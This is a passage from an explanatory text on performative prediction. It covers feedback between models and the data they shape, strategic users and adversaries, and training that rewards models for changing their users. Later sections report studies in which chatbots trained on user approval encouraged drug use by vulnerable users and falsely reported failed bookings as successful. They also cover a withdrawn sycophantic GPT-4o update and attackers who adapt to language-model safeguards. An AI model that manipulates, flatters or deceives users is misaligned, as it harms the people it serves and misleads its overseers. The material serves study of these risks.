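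Researchers can measure a model's total effect by withholding it from some users. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton et al., 2023) describes such a trial, run by the US Department of Education in 73 schools with about 38,000 students. A random half of the schools adopted a system that warns staff which students may drop out. After a year, those schools had slightly less chronic absence than the others, but no fewer suspensions or low grades.

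Such comparisons can fail if users affect one another. When half the drivers in a city see a forecast and avoid a road, the other half find it emptier too, so both groups have the same delay. Assigning whole cities or schools at random reduces this problem.

A staggered release can also provide a comparison group. Suppose a platform releases a new version in one region in March and in another in June. Between February and April, average watch time rises from 15 to 17.5 seconds in the first region and from 14 to 15 in the second. If both regions would otherwise have changed by the same amount, the new version caused 1.5 seconds of the first region's 2.5-second increase. That assumption is doubtful if the platform chose the first region because viewing there was already growing.

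When a decision depends on a cutoff, developers may not need to randomize to measure its effect. If a school tutors students whose predicted chance of graduating is below 78%, students at 77.9% and 78.1% are nearly alike except for the tutoring. Comparing their outcomes is called a regression discontinuity design.

All these methods measure the effect only during the comparison. A two-week test can measure viewers' immediate responses, but it misses habits that take a year to form.

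### Performative power

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner introduced performative power in 2022 as a measure of how far a company can move the people who use its service. Let F be a set of changes the company could make, such as alternative rankings. Let z(u) be the data that user u produces now, and z_f(u) the data that the same user would produce under change f. Then

performative power = max over f in F of the average over users of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))],

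where dist is the distance between two data points. If the video platform now predicts 10 seconds and could move its prediction by up to 4 seconds either way, its performative power over watch time is 0.5 × 4 = 2 seconds.

Sensitivity is a rate per unit of change in the model, while performative power is a total that depends on which changes the investigator considers. Performative power also counts each person's movement separately. If half the users switch from video A to video B and the other half switch from B to A, everyone's data change but the overall distribution stays the same. Performative power is therefore at least as large as the shift in the distribution caused by the same changes to the model.

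According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, a company's performative power sets an upper limit on how much it can gain by steering its users. A company with no performative power can only fit the data as they are. In a simple economic model, a monopoly has the most performative power, and two companies that offer interchangeable services have none.

### The online-search experiment

In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company, Alphabet, €2.42 billion for favouring its own price-comparison service. Google had moved rival services down its search results and displayed its own in a prominent box. In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured how much such changes affect clicks, without access to Google's systems.

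The researchers built a browser extension that picks an arrangement at random for each search and applies it in about 40 milliseconds, before the page appears. It can swap results or hide adverts and shopping boxes, but it never adds anything. Eighty-five volunteers used it between September 2023 and January 2024 and made 56,971 clicks. The researchers kept 45,625 of these, after dropping clicks from each person's first four days and from pages where the extension could not reliably identify the results.

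| Change to a Google results page | Effect on clicks |
|---|---|
| Swap the first and second results | The first result's click rate falls from 43% to 24% |
| Swap the first and third results | The first result's click rate falls by 27 percentage points |
| Swap the second and third results | The second result loses 39% of its clicks |
| Move the first result down one place and add adverts and shopping boxes | The first result loses 66% of its clicks |

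The last row covers only searches where Google would normally show a shopping box, about 3% of the total. If the outcome is whether a user clicks the first result, Google's performative power is at least 0.27. The true figure may be higher, because the extension made only mild changes.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also estimate what this could mean for a price-comparison site. Suppose 80% of its visitors come from Google, and 70% of those arrive when the site is one of the top two search results. If moving it down reduces those clicks by about 53%, Google can redirect 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53, or about 30%, of the site's traffic.

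The volunteers were people the researchers had contacted personally, so they may not be typical. However, the Commission had found a similar loss in the United Kingdom when a result dropped two places. The experiment also assumes that an altered page doesn't affect a person's later searches, so it can't measure slow effects, such as people losing trust in the top result.

On average, whichever result the extension put first received the most clicks. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues conclude that all the rankings they tried are close to stable, so a search engine that ordered results by clicks would tend to keep whichever of these orders it started with. The clicks still reflected relevance to some extent, because Google's original first result got more clicks in the top place than other results did there.

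These results don't give a value for b. The extension changed positions directly, whereas retraining changes predictions, and two results swap places only if their predictions change order. A tiny update can swap two results with nearly equal predictions and lower the first one's clicks by 19 percentage points, but the same update has no effect if the predictions are far apart.

### The Wisconsin schools study

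From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department ran a system that predicted each middle-school student's chance of graduating on time from more than 40 features. Students whose predicted chance was below about 75.5% got a high-risk label, and the department recommended that schools attend to them first. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues had graduation records for about 215,000 students with eighth-grade predictions, and they compared students just below the cutoff with students just above it.

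Among the 1,888 students closest to the cutoff, those labeled high-risk were an estimated 4.8 percentage points more likely to graduate on time than those labeled moderate-risk. But the 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from −2.0 to 11.6 points, so the label may have had no effect. When the researchers included students up to twice as far from the cutoff, the estimate fell to 2.4 points. The increase in graduation is therefore less certain than Farina and Perdomo suggest when they cite it.

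Even a definite jump would measure only the label's effect on students near the cutoff, not its effect on students at much higher risk or the effect of the whole system. If a school has a fixed number of tutoring hours, students just below the cutoff may gain hours that students just above it lose, so the graduation rate could jump at the cutoff without rising overall. A jump also would not show which kind of help worked. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that nobody systematically recorded what schools did in response to the scores.

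Perdomo, Britton and colleagues ran a second test that didn't rely on the cutoff. The department trained a new model every year, so similar students in different years got slightly different predictions. If the predictions affected graduation, adding them to the students' other data should make graduation easier to forecast, but it made no detectable difference.

The study's figures can be used to estimate b roughly, with the graduation rate as the outcome. The 1,888 students were within one percentage point of the cutoff on either side, so lowering every prediction by one point would newly label about 0.44% of all students high-risk. If the label raised each of these students' chances of graduating by 4.8 points, the overall graduation rate would rise by 0.02 points, making b about −0.02. Using the top of the confidence interval for that gain, b would be about −0.05. Both figures would be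 somewhat further from zero for the districts that regularly used the system, because the comparison included only those districts. The feedback is also slow because the department had to wait for students to reach graduation age. The model for 2020–21 used data on eighth-graders from 2011–12 to 2015–16.

### Recovering feedback strength from three models

If nothing but the model changes the data, developers can calculate b from ordinary retraining. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, by Moritz Hardt, shows that three successive models are enough. Under squared error and z = a + bθ, each change of model is b times the previous one, so

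b = (θ₂ − θ₁)/(θ₁ − θ₀).

For the models 0, 1 and 1.5, this gives b = 0.5/1 = 0.5. Then a = θ₁ − bθ₀ = 1, and the stable point is a/(1 − b) = 2. Developers can deploy 2 immediately rather than approach it over many rounds. This also works when retraining diverges, as in the earlier calculation with b = 1.2.

Real models make many predictions at once, and feedback may be stronger for some than for others. Hardt's formula for a single overall b then gives an average weighted toward the predictions that changed more. Suppose predictions for ten equally common kinds of video all rise by 1 in the first retraining. If b is 0.5 for nine kinds and 1.2 for the tenth, the formula gives 0.57, even though predictions for the tenth kind will change by more with each retraining. Applying the formula to each kind separately reveals the difference.

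External drift makes the method unreliable. Suppose there is no feedback, and a rises from 1 to 1.5 between the two retrainings. The models are again 0, 1 and 1.5, and the formula again gives 0.5. If b is constant, the formula's result is

b + (change in a)/(θ₁ − θ₀).

The error grows as retraining converges, because each retraining changes the model less. If the last retraining moved the model by only 0.01, a drift of 0.01 adds 1 to the estimate. Random error in the data has a similar effect.

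More rounds help only if developers know something about the drift. If a rises by the same amount c every round, a fourth model is enough, because each change in the model is b times the previous change plus c. For example, if the successive models are 0, 1, 1.7 and 2.25, the changes are 1, 0.7 and 0.55. Then 0.7 = b + c and 0.55 = 0.7b + c, so b is 0.5 and c is 0.2. If the drift can take any form, developers need a comparison within the same round, such as deploying two models at once.

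### Detecting self-induced drift in a data stream

Sometimes developers don't know whether their model affects the data at all. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test for this called CheckerBoard, for models that sort a stream of cases into classes. The test temporarily replaces the model's predictions with an artificial pattern that predicts class 1 in some bands of one feature's range and class 0 in the others, then swaps the two after a set number of cases. It checks whether cases of each class become more or less common when the pattern labels them correctly than when it labels them wrongly. Drift from other causes is unlikely to follow the schedule of swaps, so a difference suggests that the predictions caused it.

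Gower-Winter and colleagues tested CheckerBoard on simulated streams of 100,000 cases, in which correct predictions made similar cases more common. The test detected feedback more often when the feedback was stronger or the swaps were further apart. In streams without feedback, it raised a false alarm in 0 to 20% of runs. Sudden external changes did little harm unless they came more often than the swaps. Gradual drift did not lower the detection rate, but the researchers warn that a cluster of cases drifting from one band to another between swaps could still mislead the test.

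The experiments compared CheckerBoard with two standard drift detectors, ADWIN and DDM. When paired with a simple model that caused feedback, ADWIN, which here monitored the features, detected all but the weakest feedback and did better than CheckerBoard. But it can't tell shift caused by the model from external drift. DDM, which looks for a rising error rate, never detected the feedback, because feedback can make cases easier to predict.

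No real datasets with known self-induced drift were available, so the researchers added simulated feedback to three existing ones. CheckerBoard detected nearly all the feedback, except the weakest, in the drinking-water and loan data. It failed on the credit-card data, where only 0.17% of cases belonged to the rarer class.

The test also requires developers to misclassify some cases on purpose, which would be hard to justify in medicine. It works less well if the real model still handles part of the stream, especially once that model has reached a stable point. The data then stop changing, even though the model may still be shaping them. A positive result shows only that feedback exists, not whether b is 0.1 or 1.2.

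### Whether real feedback strengths are below 1

These studies do not establish whether the feedback strength ρ is usually below 1, which would guarantee convergence for suitable losses. The Wisconsin figures suggest weak feedback in one system. The search experiment found a large influence, which *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* cites as evidence that a model's effect on its data is more than a minor error term. But ρ can be below 1 even when the influence is large, as in the cooking example.

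Measurements can show that ρ is above 1 more easily than that it is below 1. Sensitivity is the steepest response between any two models, so each comparison gives only a lower limit on it. Under squared error, one reliably measured response of 1.2 would show that ρ is above 1, but many responses of 0.5 would not show that it is below 1, because the response could be steeper between models that nobody has compared.

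For developers deciding whether to keep retraining, the response near the models they deploy is more useful than this worst case. They can estimate it by randomly assigning users to the current model or its retrained successor. They should also look at smaller groups, because in Wisconsin an overall b of −0.02 is compatible with a jump of several points for students at the cutoff.

Few comparable measurements exist for AI assistants and agents. Outside researchers can rearrange the fixed list of results on a search page, and clicks are easy to count. An assistant's answer, however, can affect an essay, a piece of software or a later decision that the assistant's developers never see. Agents that act on shared files or markets also affect people in the comparison group. Some researchers have tracked changes in human language since chatbots appeared, but calculating b would also require knowing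 how much those changes alter the next model.

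## Users and adversaries who adapt to each new version

The number b in z = a + bθ describes how a whole population reacts to a model, but not why. Research on strategic classification starts with the individual, who wants a better decision, knows or guesses something about the model, and can change some of the features it uses by spending effort or money.

### Best responses

A person's best response is the set of features that leaves the largest gain after subtracting the cost of the change. Perdomo and colleagues assume that an applicant with feature x, facing a model that predicts default with weight θ, picks the new value x′ that maximizes

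−θx′ − (x′ − x)²/(2ε).

The first term is the benefit of a lower predicted risk, and the second is the cost. Each further unit of change brings the same gain, θ, but the cost of the next unit rises with the distance already covered, as (x − x′)/ε. The applicant stops when the two are equal, which gives

x′ = x − εθ.

A larger ε means features are easier to change. If everyone responds this way, a one-unit change in θ moves every data point by ε, so ε is also the sensitivity.

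Suppose a bank predicts how many payments an applicant will miss next year from their card use, the share of their credit limit that they have borrowed. Each standard deviation of card use above the average goes with 0.5 more missed payments, so the first version has θ = 0.5. If ε is 4, an applicant one standard deviation above average lowers their card use by 4 × 0.5 = 2 standard deviations, perhaps by paying off the cards just before the bank checks and borrowing again afterwards. The bank then predicts one fewer missed payment, and the effort is equivalent to 0.5 missed payments to the applicant. Their real payment habits stay the same.

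Now suppose that a random half of all applicants use this trick. Low card use becomes weaker evidence of good habits, and when the bank retrains, the best-fitting weight is 0.5/(1 + s²/4), where s is the shift. With s = 2, the second version has θ = 0.25. The same applicant now lowers their card use by only 1, for a gain of 0.25 and a cost of 0.125. That makes card use more informative again, so the third version has θ = 0.4. The weights settle at about 0.34. With ε = 12 they never settle, and end up alternating between about 0.44 and 0.06. The bank keeps giving up on card use because people game it, then returns to it because they have stopped. (If all applicants shifted by the same amount, the bank could correct for it completely by raising its baseline prediction.)

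The applicant in this example starts each round from their original card use. Perdomo and colleagues assume the same in their simulation, although WhyNot, a software package that includes the simulation, also has a setting in which changes carry over from one round to the next. With that setting, the applicant would start the second round one standard deviation below average and move to two below.

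People respond less smoothly when they care only about a yes-or-no decision. If approval is worth 0.5 and ε is 4, an applicant will move up to 2 standard deviations to pass the cutoff, but won't move at all if it is further away. A slightly stricter cutoff can therefore make one person give up a large change and another start changing.

### The 2020 credit simulation

Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on credit records from a competition on the data-science site Kaggle. The records they used covered 18,357 people, 45% of whom had defaulted, and included ten features for each person. Simulated applicants could change the share of their credit they used, their number of open credit lines and their number of real-estate loans. These changes did not alter the recorded default outcomes, so every change was gaming. The lender used logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features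 into a probability, with a penalty on large weights to make the loss strongly convex.

The researchers ran the simulation with ε at 0.01, 1, 100 and 1,000. As in their smaller simulation with two changeable features, retraining converged when ε was small but not when it was large. The penalty gives a minimum curvature γ of about 0.054, and the smoothness β is at least 2, so their convergence theorem requires ε to be below about 0.027. Only the run at 0.01 met this condition.

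That limit is very cautious here. In Brown and colleagues' version of the simulation, with three groups of applicants, retraining also converged at ε = 1 and ε = 25. One likely reason is that γ counts only the curvature from the penalty, while the prediction errors on real records add more. Accuracy also levelled off long before the model stopped changing, so a lender that cares only about accuracy might not need to wait for convergence. But both simulations assume that applicants know the model's weights and follow the formula exactly, so they test retraining but provide no evidence about how real applicants behave.

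### Gaming and real improvement

When people change a feature that a model uses, they sometimes change the outcome it predicts too. Kehrenberg and colleagues mention a family that buys books because a model predicts students' success from the number of books at home. The purchase is gaming if nobody reads the books, but it may be an improvement if the student does.

In the bank example, suppose lower card use really prevents missed payments. Half the applicants lower their card use by 2, and each misses one fewer payment. The old relation between card use and missed payments still fits the new data, so retraining keeps the weight at 0.5. When the same change was only a trick, retraining halved the weight. Retraining may therefore seem to reward improvement and discourage gaming.

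The distinction isn't reliable, for two reasons. First, applicants still benefit from the trick after the weights settle at 0.34. They gain about 0.47 at a cost of about 0.23, because card use remains informative about the half of applicants who don't game it. Second, people who know such tricks may differ from people who don't. Suppose they are better informed about money in general and would have missed one payment fewer anyway. The records then look exactly as they would after a real improvement, with half the applicants showing lower card use and fewer missed payments. Retraining returns a weight of 0.5 in both cases, although in one of them the model has only led applicants to look more creditworthy.

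The total number of missed payments would fall after a real improvement and stay the same after gaming. A better job market could also lower it, so the bank would still need a randomized comparison.

### Who moves first

In the examples so far, the bank deploys a model, applicants adapt, and the bank retrains on the result. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) shows that this order depends on which side updates faster. The slower side leads, because the faster side finishes adapting before the slower side can move again.

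How spammers adapt to a spam filter depends on how often it retrains. If the filter stays unchanged for months, spammers write whatever gets past it. If it retrains every few hours and spammers change their emails once a week, nearly all the clicks on those emails come after the filter has reacted. Spammers then do better with emails that cause the filter to retrain in their favour than with emails that beat the current version.

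A bank that updates slowly should look for an optimal point, called a Stackelberg solution in game theory. But both sides can do better if the bank instead updates quickly and lets the applicants lead. Zrnic and colleagues analyse one case in which applicants can raise a feature by up to a fixed limit, and the bank predicts an outcome as θ times that feature. The table shows the results for a limit of 2, when the true outcome rises by 1 per unit of the unaltered feature.

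| Who leads | Applicants' shift | Bank's weight θ | Applicants' gain | Bank's extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Applicants | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

When the bank leads, applicants shift as far as the limit allows, whatever weight the bank chooses, so the bank protects itself by choosing a low weight. When the applicants lead and shift by μ, the bank chooses a weight of 1/(1 + μ²). The applicants' gain is then μ/(1 + μ²), which is largest at μ = 1 because a larger shift would lower the bank's weight too much.

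The advantage depends on applicants acting together. One applicant among thousands has almost no effect on the retrained weight, so each does best by shifting the full 2. If they all do, the weight drops to 0.2 and everyone gains only 0.4. The example also assumes that the bank has no adjustable baseline, which it could use to cancel a shift that everyone shares.

Some groups do coordinate. Zrnic and colleagues cite a study by Möhlmann and Zalmanson of ride-share drivers who log off at the same time, wait for the pricing algorithm to raise fares in response to the apparent shortage, and then log back on. The tactic works because the algorithm reacts quickly. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* describes research on a less direct form of coordination among TikTok users. Some changed what they followed and shared to influence other people's feeds as well as their own, in an effort to resist the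 suppression of marginalized identities.

### Slow reactions and rumours

A loan applicant may take months to build a credit history in response to a new classifier, as *State Dependent Performative Prediction with Stochastic Approximation* (2021) points out. The bank may have replaced the classifier by then.

A mixture of fast and slow users can make retraining steadier. In the navigation example, where the delay is 1 − 1.2θ, exact retraining makes the forecasts swing more widely each round. If half the drivers instead follow the current forecast and half follow the previous one, the forecasts after a starting value of 0 are 1, 0.4, 0.16, 0.66 and 0.51, and they settle at about 0.45. The slow drivers respond to the previous forecast while the fast ones respond to the current one, which has swung the other way, so their reactions partly cancel. Slow users don't stop a runaway loop, because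 all the reactions in such a loop push the same way. With b = 1.2, the same mixture only lowers the growth from 20% to about 13% per round.

Brown and colleagues prove that when some groups respond to older versions, retraining still converges whenever the feedback strength ρ is below 1. This condition is looser than the one they give for populations whose new state can depend on the old one in any way.

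People may also react to mistaken beliefs about a model. Most applicants never see a bank's weights, so they go by advice from friends, news reports and their own refusals. If a rumour puts the weight on card use at 0.5 when it is really 0.25, applicants lower their card use by 2 instead of 1. When the rumour changes, the data change too, even if the bank keeps the same model. The distribution map D(θ) can't represent this because it depends only on the model. Publishing an explanation of a model may shift a company's data as much as retraining the model would.

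### People who steer their recommendations

Recommender systems give users a reason to act strategically even when they and the company want the same thing. Someone may enjoy a song but skip it for fear of getting dozens like it. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) used a music player they had built to test whether people do this.

Researchers recruited 750 people online and analysed the behaviour of 657 after excluding those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved in extremely unusual ways. Each person listened for two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart songs. The player chose every song at random, so participants' actions had no effect on what they heard in the sessions, and only the instructions differed.

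At the start, the researchers told a random half of the participants that they would get personal recommendations at the end. They told the rest that the study was about the musical tastes of the general population. Before the second session, they told a random third that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and another third that it would give more weight to listening time. They told the remaining third nothing about how it worked.

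| Comparison | Difference in behaviour |
|---|---|
| Told that likes matter, against told nothing | 2.9 more likes and dislikes |
| Told that listening time matters, against told nothing | 3.0 fewer likes and dislikes |
| Expecting personal recommendations, against not expecting them | 3.6 more likes and dislikes, and 3.0 more skips within five seconds |

Participants who were told that likes matter gave 11.7 likes and dislikes on average, compared with 6.4 for those who were told that listening time matters. An engineer who read both groups' logs without knowing about the instructions might conclude that the first group had much stronger opinions about music.

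Cen and colleagues argue that participants weren't only doing what they thought the researchers wanted, because the instructions about listening time reduced likes without mentioning likes. People who expected recommendations also clicked more on controls that no instructions had mentioned. They moved through songs faster, apparently giving up some enjoyment to teach the algorithm more.

One result fits the strategic explanation less well. People who expected recommendations had more reason to use the information about the algorithm, but it didn't affect them noticeably more than it affected the others. Cen and colleagues call this surprising and suggest that participants relied on what they already believed about music apps. The evidence on listening time was also weak. People who had heard that listening time mattered varied it somewhat more between songs, but the difference was not statistically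 significant after the researchers corrected for testing several outcomes.

Strategic behaviour extended beyond young and expert users. Participants over 35 also responded to the instructions. Expecting recommendations added 4.7 likes and dislikes among frequent users of music apps, but only 1.5 among the rest. In a survey afterwards, nearly half of the participants reported steering algorithms in daily life, some by using private browsing windows or keeping separate accounts for different moods.

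Because the songs were random, the experiment could not show what happens when a recommender learns from such behaviour. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied this in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, using a large field experiment on a short-video platform. The platform ran a campaign to promote certain content, and viewers' responses revealed a high demand for it that their routine behaviour had not shown. The recommender learned from those responses, and what it showed viewers stayed different after the campaign. This strengthened the engagement habits that the campaign was supposed to weaken. The viewers were responding to a campaign rather than steering the algorithm, but the experiment shows that a temporary change in behaviour can have a lasting effect through retraining.

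### Adversaries

A bank may still be glad to lend to an applicant who games its model. But spammers and fraudsters gain only when the detector fails, so they look for whatever the current version misses. Perdomo and colleagues note that a fraud detector therefore affects the features of the fraud it is later used to detect.

The reaction can be abrupt. Suppose a filter can check each email for only one of two kinds of spam, A or B. If it checks for one kind even slightly more often, every spammer sends the other. As with the school's tutoring cutoff, a tiny change in the model reverses the data, so a filter that retrains once a week on the latest spam always checks for the kind spammers have just stopped sending. A filter that picked A or B at random for each email, with equal odds, would catch half the spam.

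Speed helps the defender more clearly here than it helped the bank. Zrnic and colleagues point out that when one side's gain is the other's loss, moving second is never worse than moving first, and it is strictly better if the game has no equilibrium in fixed choices. A filter that updates after the spammers have committed to A can catch all their spam.

Planning ahead is harder. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that in strategic classification, even finding a local optimum can be computationally hard. A local optimum is a classifier that the defender can't improve by changing its decision on any single case. The problem is PLS-hard, so it is at least as hard as a class of problems where it is quick to check whether a small change helps, but improving step by step may take an enormous number of steps.

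A detector loses accuracy faster when attackers learn faster. Suppose a new fraud detector catches 95% of attempts, and every week half of the fraudsters whose methods it catches switch to one that it misses. Without retraining, the detector catches 48% after one week, 24% after two and 12% after three. If the developers could restore it to 95% every day, its catch rate would never fall below about 86%. But they would need to learn about new methods within a day, which is difficult when victims take weeks to notice a fraud.

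The log also over-represents the old methods. Suppose the detector catches 950 of 1,000 attempts, and victims report 10 of the 50 it misses. Only about 1% of the known fraud in the next training set then comes from methods the detector misses, even though fraudsters are about to adopt these methods.

Developers can easily overestimate a detector's accuracy by testing it on past attacks. If they set aside a random sample of their records for testing, the detector trains on some attacks that came later than those in the test. Testing only on attacks that came after the training data avoids this, but those attackers were adapting to the detector in use at the time. The result therefore reflects adaptation to an older version and external drift, such as new payment methods, but not adaptation to the new version.

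Safeguards on language models face the same kind of search. These safeguards include classifiers that screen requests and training that makes a model refuse harmful ones. An attacker can usually see whether an attempt succeeded and try again, while the safeguard stays the same until its developers update it. A high score against a fixed list of known attacks is therefore weak evidence that a safeguard will stop someone who has had time to adapt. Developers learn more by having skilled testers adapt their attacks to the particular safeguard before its release.

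Ordinary users adapt to safeguards as well. If a model refuses to answer a nurse's question about a drug overdose, the nurse may rephrase it until the model answers. In the developers' records, the nurse's repeated attempts can look much like an attacker's. If the next safeguard is trained to block this pattern, it will refuse more legitimate users, who will then have more reason to reword their requests.

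## When training rewards a model for changing its users

Users who reword a request or skip a song adapt for their own purposes. Training can also favour models that change their users, depending on what counts towards the training score.

In exact retraining, self-induced shift is only a side effect. When the score also covers what happens after deployment, causing that shift becomes a way to raise the score. This is why the two methods gave different results for the cooking videos when only half the viewers responded to the prediction. Retraining led to a prediction of 20 seconds, while minimizing performative risk led to a prediction of 10 seconds, which made viewers easier to predict.

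### Present, revealed and pursued incentives

Krueger and colleagues distinguish three conditions that an incentive can meet. An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would raise the learner's score. It is revealed if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would learn to perform the behaviour more often than chance. It is pursued if the learner actually performs the behaviour.

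Suppose some readers of a news site are hard to predict. Driving them away would make the recommender more accurate, so there is an incentive to do it. If engineers train the recommender one click at a time, the incentive stays hidden because no update depends on who returns next month. If they also compare several recommenders after a month and keep the most accurate, they may reveal the incentive. The recommender might still not pursue it, perhaps because it is hard to learn which articles drive those readers away.

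Developers routinely hide incentives from models. For example, a model would score better on a test if it had trained on the answers, so developers keep the answers out of the training data. The incentive still exists, and a change in the training procedure can reveal it even if the score stays the same. Good behaviour is weak evidence that an incentive is hidden, because the learner may have lacked the capacity or data to pursue it.

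### The 2020 experiments

To get around that last problem, Krueger and colleagues built tests so simple that a learner would almost certainly pursue any incentive revealed to it. In one, the learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the intended prediction for each is 0. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the first number, the second will be exactly zero in the next round. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, the intended predictions give a total squared error that averages 2 per round. Always predicting just over 0.5 for the first number lowers this to about 1.25, because it adds 0.25 to the error on the first number and removes the error of 1 on the second.

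Ordinary gradient descent passed the test because each update depends only on the current round's error. The update pulls the prediction back towards 0, even if moving away from 0 would bring a benefit in the next round.

The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training. It trains many learners in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment, and at regular intervals replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. Learners whose predictions happen to rise above 0.5 have lower losses afterwards, so the outer loop tends to copy them. Large populations often failed the test.

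The other simple test is a prisoner's dilemma an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting earns ½ more than cooperating in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by 1. An agent that always defects gets −½ per round, and one that always cooperates gets 0. The researchers set the training to count only the current reward, so the intended behavior was to defect. Cooperation would mean that training had taken into account the agent's effect on its future rewards. Basic training led to defection, while the outer loop often led to cooperation, especially with large populations and short intervals.

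One reason is that the outer loop can compare results over a longer period than a single update covers. But some agents cooperated even when the outer loop compared them after every round. Agents mostly repeat their previous move, so an agent that is cooperating now has probably just cooperated and is receiving the reward for it. The researchers checked this explanation using Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action from past rewards, without an outer loop. When they chose a favourable starting point, the agent mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs. Without that starting point, it always learned to defect.

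Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender with ten types of reader and ten types of article. They assumed that seeing an article made readers more interested in that type, and that readers who liked the top article became more likely to return. One type of reader usually came to dominate the audience. When an outer loop copied the most accurate recommenders every ten steps, accuracy rose faster, but the audience and its interests also changed faster. Greater accuracy doesn't fully explain the faster change, because among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, those from the outer loop caused more change at the same level of accuracy, though below 60% they caused less.

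### Context swapping

The same researchers proposed a remedy, context swapping, in which learners move to a different copy of the environment after every round. When an agent cooperates, the reward then goes to a competitor, the next agent to arrive, so the outer loop stops favouring cooperation. In both simple tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to its level under ordinary training. The main exception was a population of ten agents compared after every round, where cooperation was as high as 20%.

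Context swapping did not noticeably reduce the shift in the simulated recommender, and without the outer loop it made learning worse. In the simple tests, every copy of the environment posed the same problem. The simulated audiences started out identical but diverged, and Krueger and colleagues suggest that what worked for one audience was then wrong for the next.

### Choosing between released versions

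A company can create an outer loop unintentionally by running A/B tests, in which it gives different versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users and compares the results. Suppose users rate a frank chatbot 7 out of 10 and a flattering one 6, but anyone who was flattered the day before is in a good mood and rates every reply 2 points higher. The frank version scores higher with new users. But if each group keeps its version for two weeks, the flattering one averages about 7.9 and wins, because most of its ratings come from users it has already changed. When the company builds its next candidates from the winner, it does the equivalent of the copying step in population-based training.

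Reassigning users at random every day would work like context swapping. Both versions would benefit equally from the good moods, and the frank version would win by 8 to 7. But reassignment would not help if flattery made people like flattery itself more, since they would then rate the flattering version higher whichever version they had used the day before.

Selection among releases is a weaker force than training. A company may compare only a handful of candidates, whereas the agents in the 2020 tests usually failed only when populations were large and selection was frequent. But a company's candidates don't vary at random. If engineers have already trained some of them on user feedback, the A/B test only has to pick one of those.

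### Training on user approval

Developers can also put users' approval directly into the training score. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta did this with the heart emoji that users can add to its chatbot's replies. Meta trained a reward model, a program that predicts ratings, to estimate how likely a reply was to get a heart. Meta then trained the chatbot to raise that estimate along with its scores for helpfulness and safety.

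In a live test, the version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more hearts than the baseline, and a version with a third of that weight received 9.7% more. The tone became "more positive and bubbly", while helpfulness and safety scores fell. Too much weight on hearts produced repetitive sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often give a heart as they end a conversation, so some of the extra hearts may come from more goodbyes rather than more satisfied users.

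Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to be active a week later. They also suggest blocking releases that would lower the predicted number of hearts, alongside other checks. If whatever leads users to give hearts also brings them back, this rule would indirectly select for models that retain users.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what this kind of training can lead to when some users approve of harmful replies. They trained small language models in repeated rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. Within a few rounds, a chatbot in a therapy setting was encouraging drug use by users who wanted that encouragement, and a booking assistant was reporting failed bookings as successful.

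In a further experiment, only 2% of the simulated therapy users rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to give it to them while responding appropriately to nearly everyone else. It identified them by cues in their background information that suggested they were gullible or overdependent, and it still learned to target them when the researchers used different cues. Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (unwarranted flattery or agreement) showed no difference between this chatbot and the original model.

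Safeguards were only partly effective. Even when standard safety data made up 75% of the training data, it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, although it improved the model's test scores. Filtering out conversations that another model judged harmful stopped the false booking reports, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead.

Most of these chatbots exploited what users already approved of and did not need to change the users. The clearest exception was a setting where users were undecided about something harmful, such as trying a drug, and gave higher ratings later in the conversation if they went ahead. Training therefore rewarded the chatbot for influencing their decision, and it learned to leave out the risks. Williams and colleagues call this setup unrealistic. They also tried conversations of up to ten steps, which could give a chatbot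 more time to influence people, but training was too unstable to produce more harm than with one or two steps.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began a full rollback on 28 April.

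The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It calls this an early assessment and does not estimate how much each change contributed.

User approval also affected which version the company released. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that OpenAI narrowed many candidates to a handful and tested them on some of its users. According to four employees, people preferred the replies of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and the company trusted the favourable user data.

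The rollback restored the March version, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries count among the updates that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called too sycophantic. OpenAI kept that version because it had improved at mathematics, science and coding.

In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how users' interactions evolve. Yet users' daily return rate, a longer-term measure than a thumbs-up, favoured the same version. The update was live for only a few days, so it provides little evidence about whether flattery changes users in ways that lead them to reward more of it later.

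### How much people reward agreement

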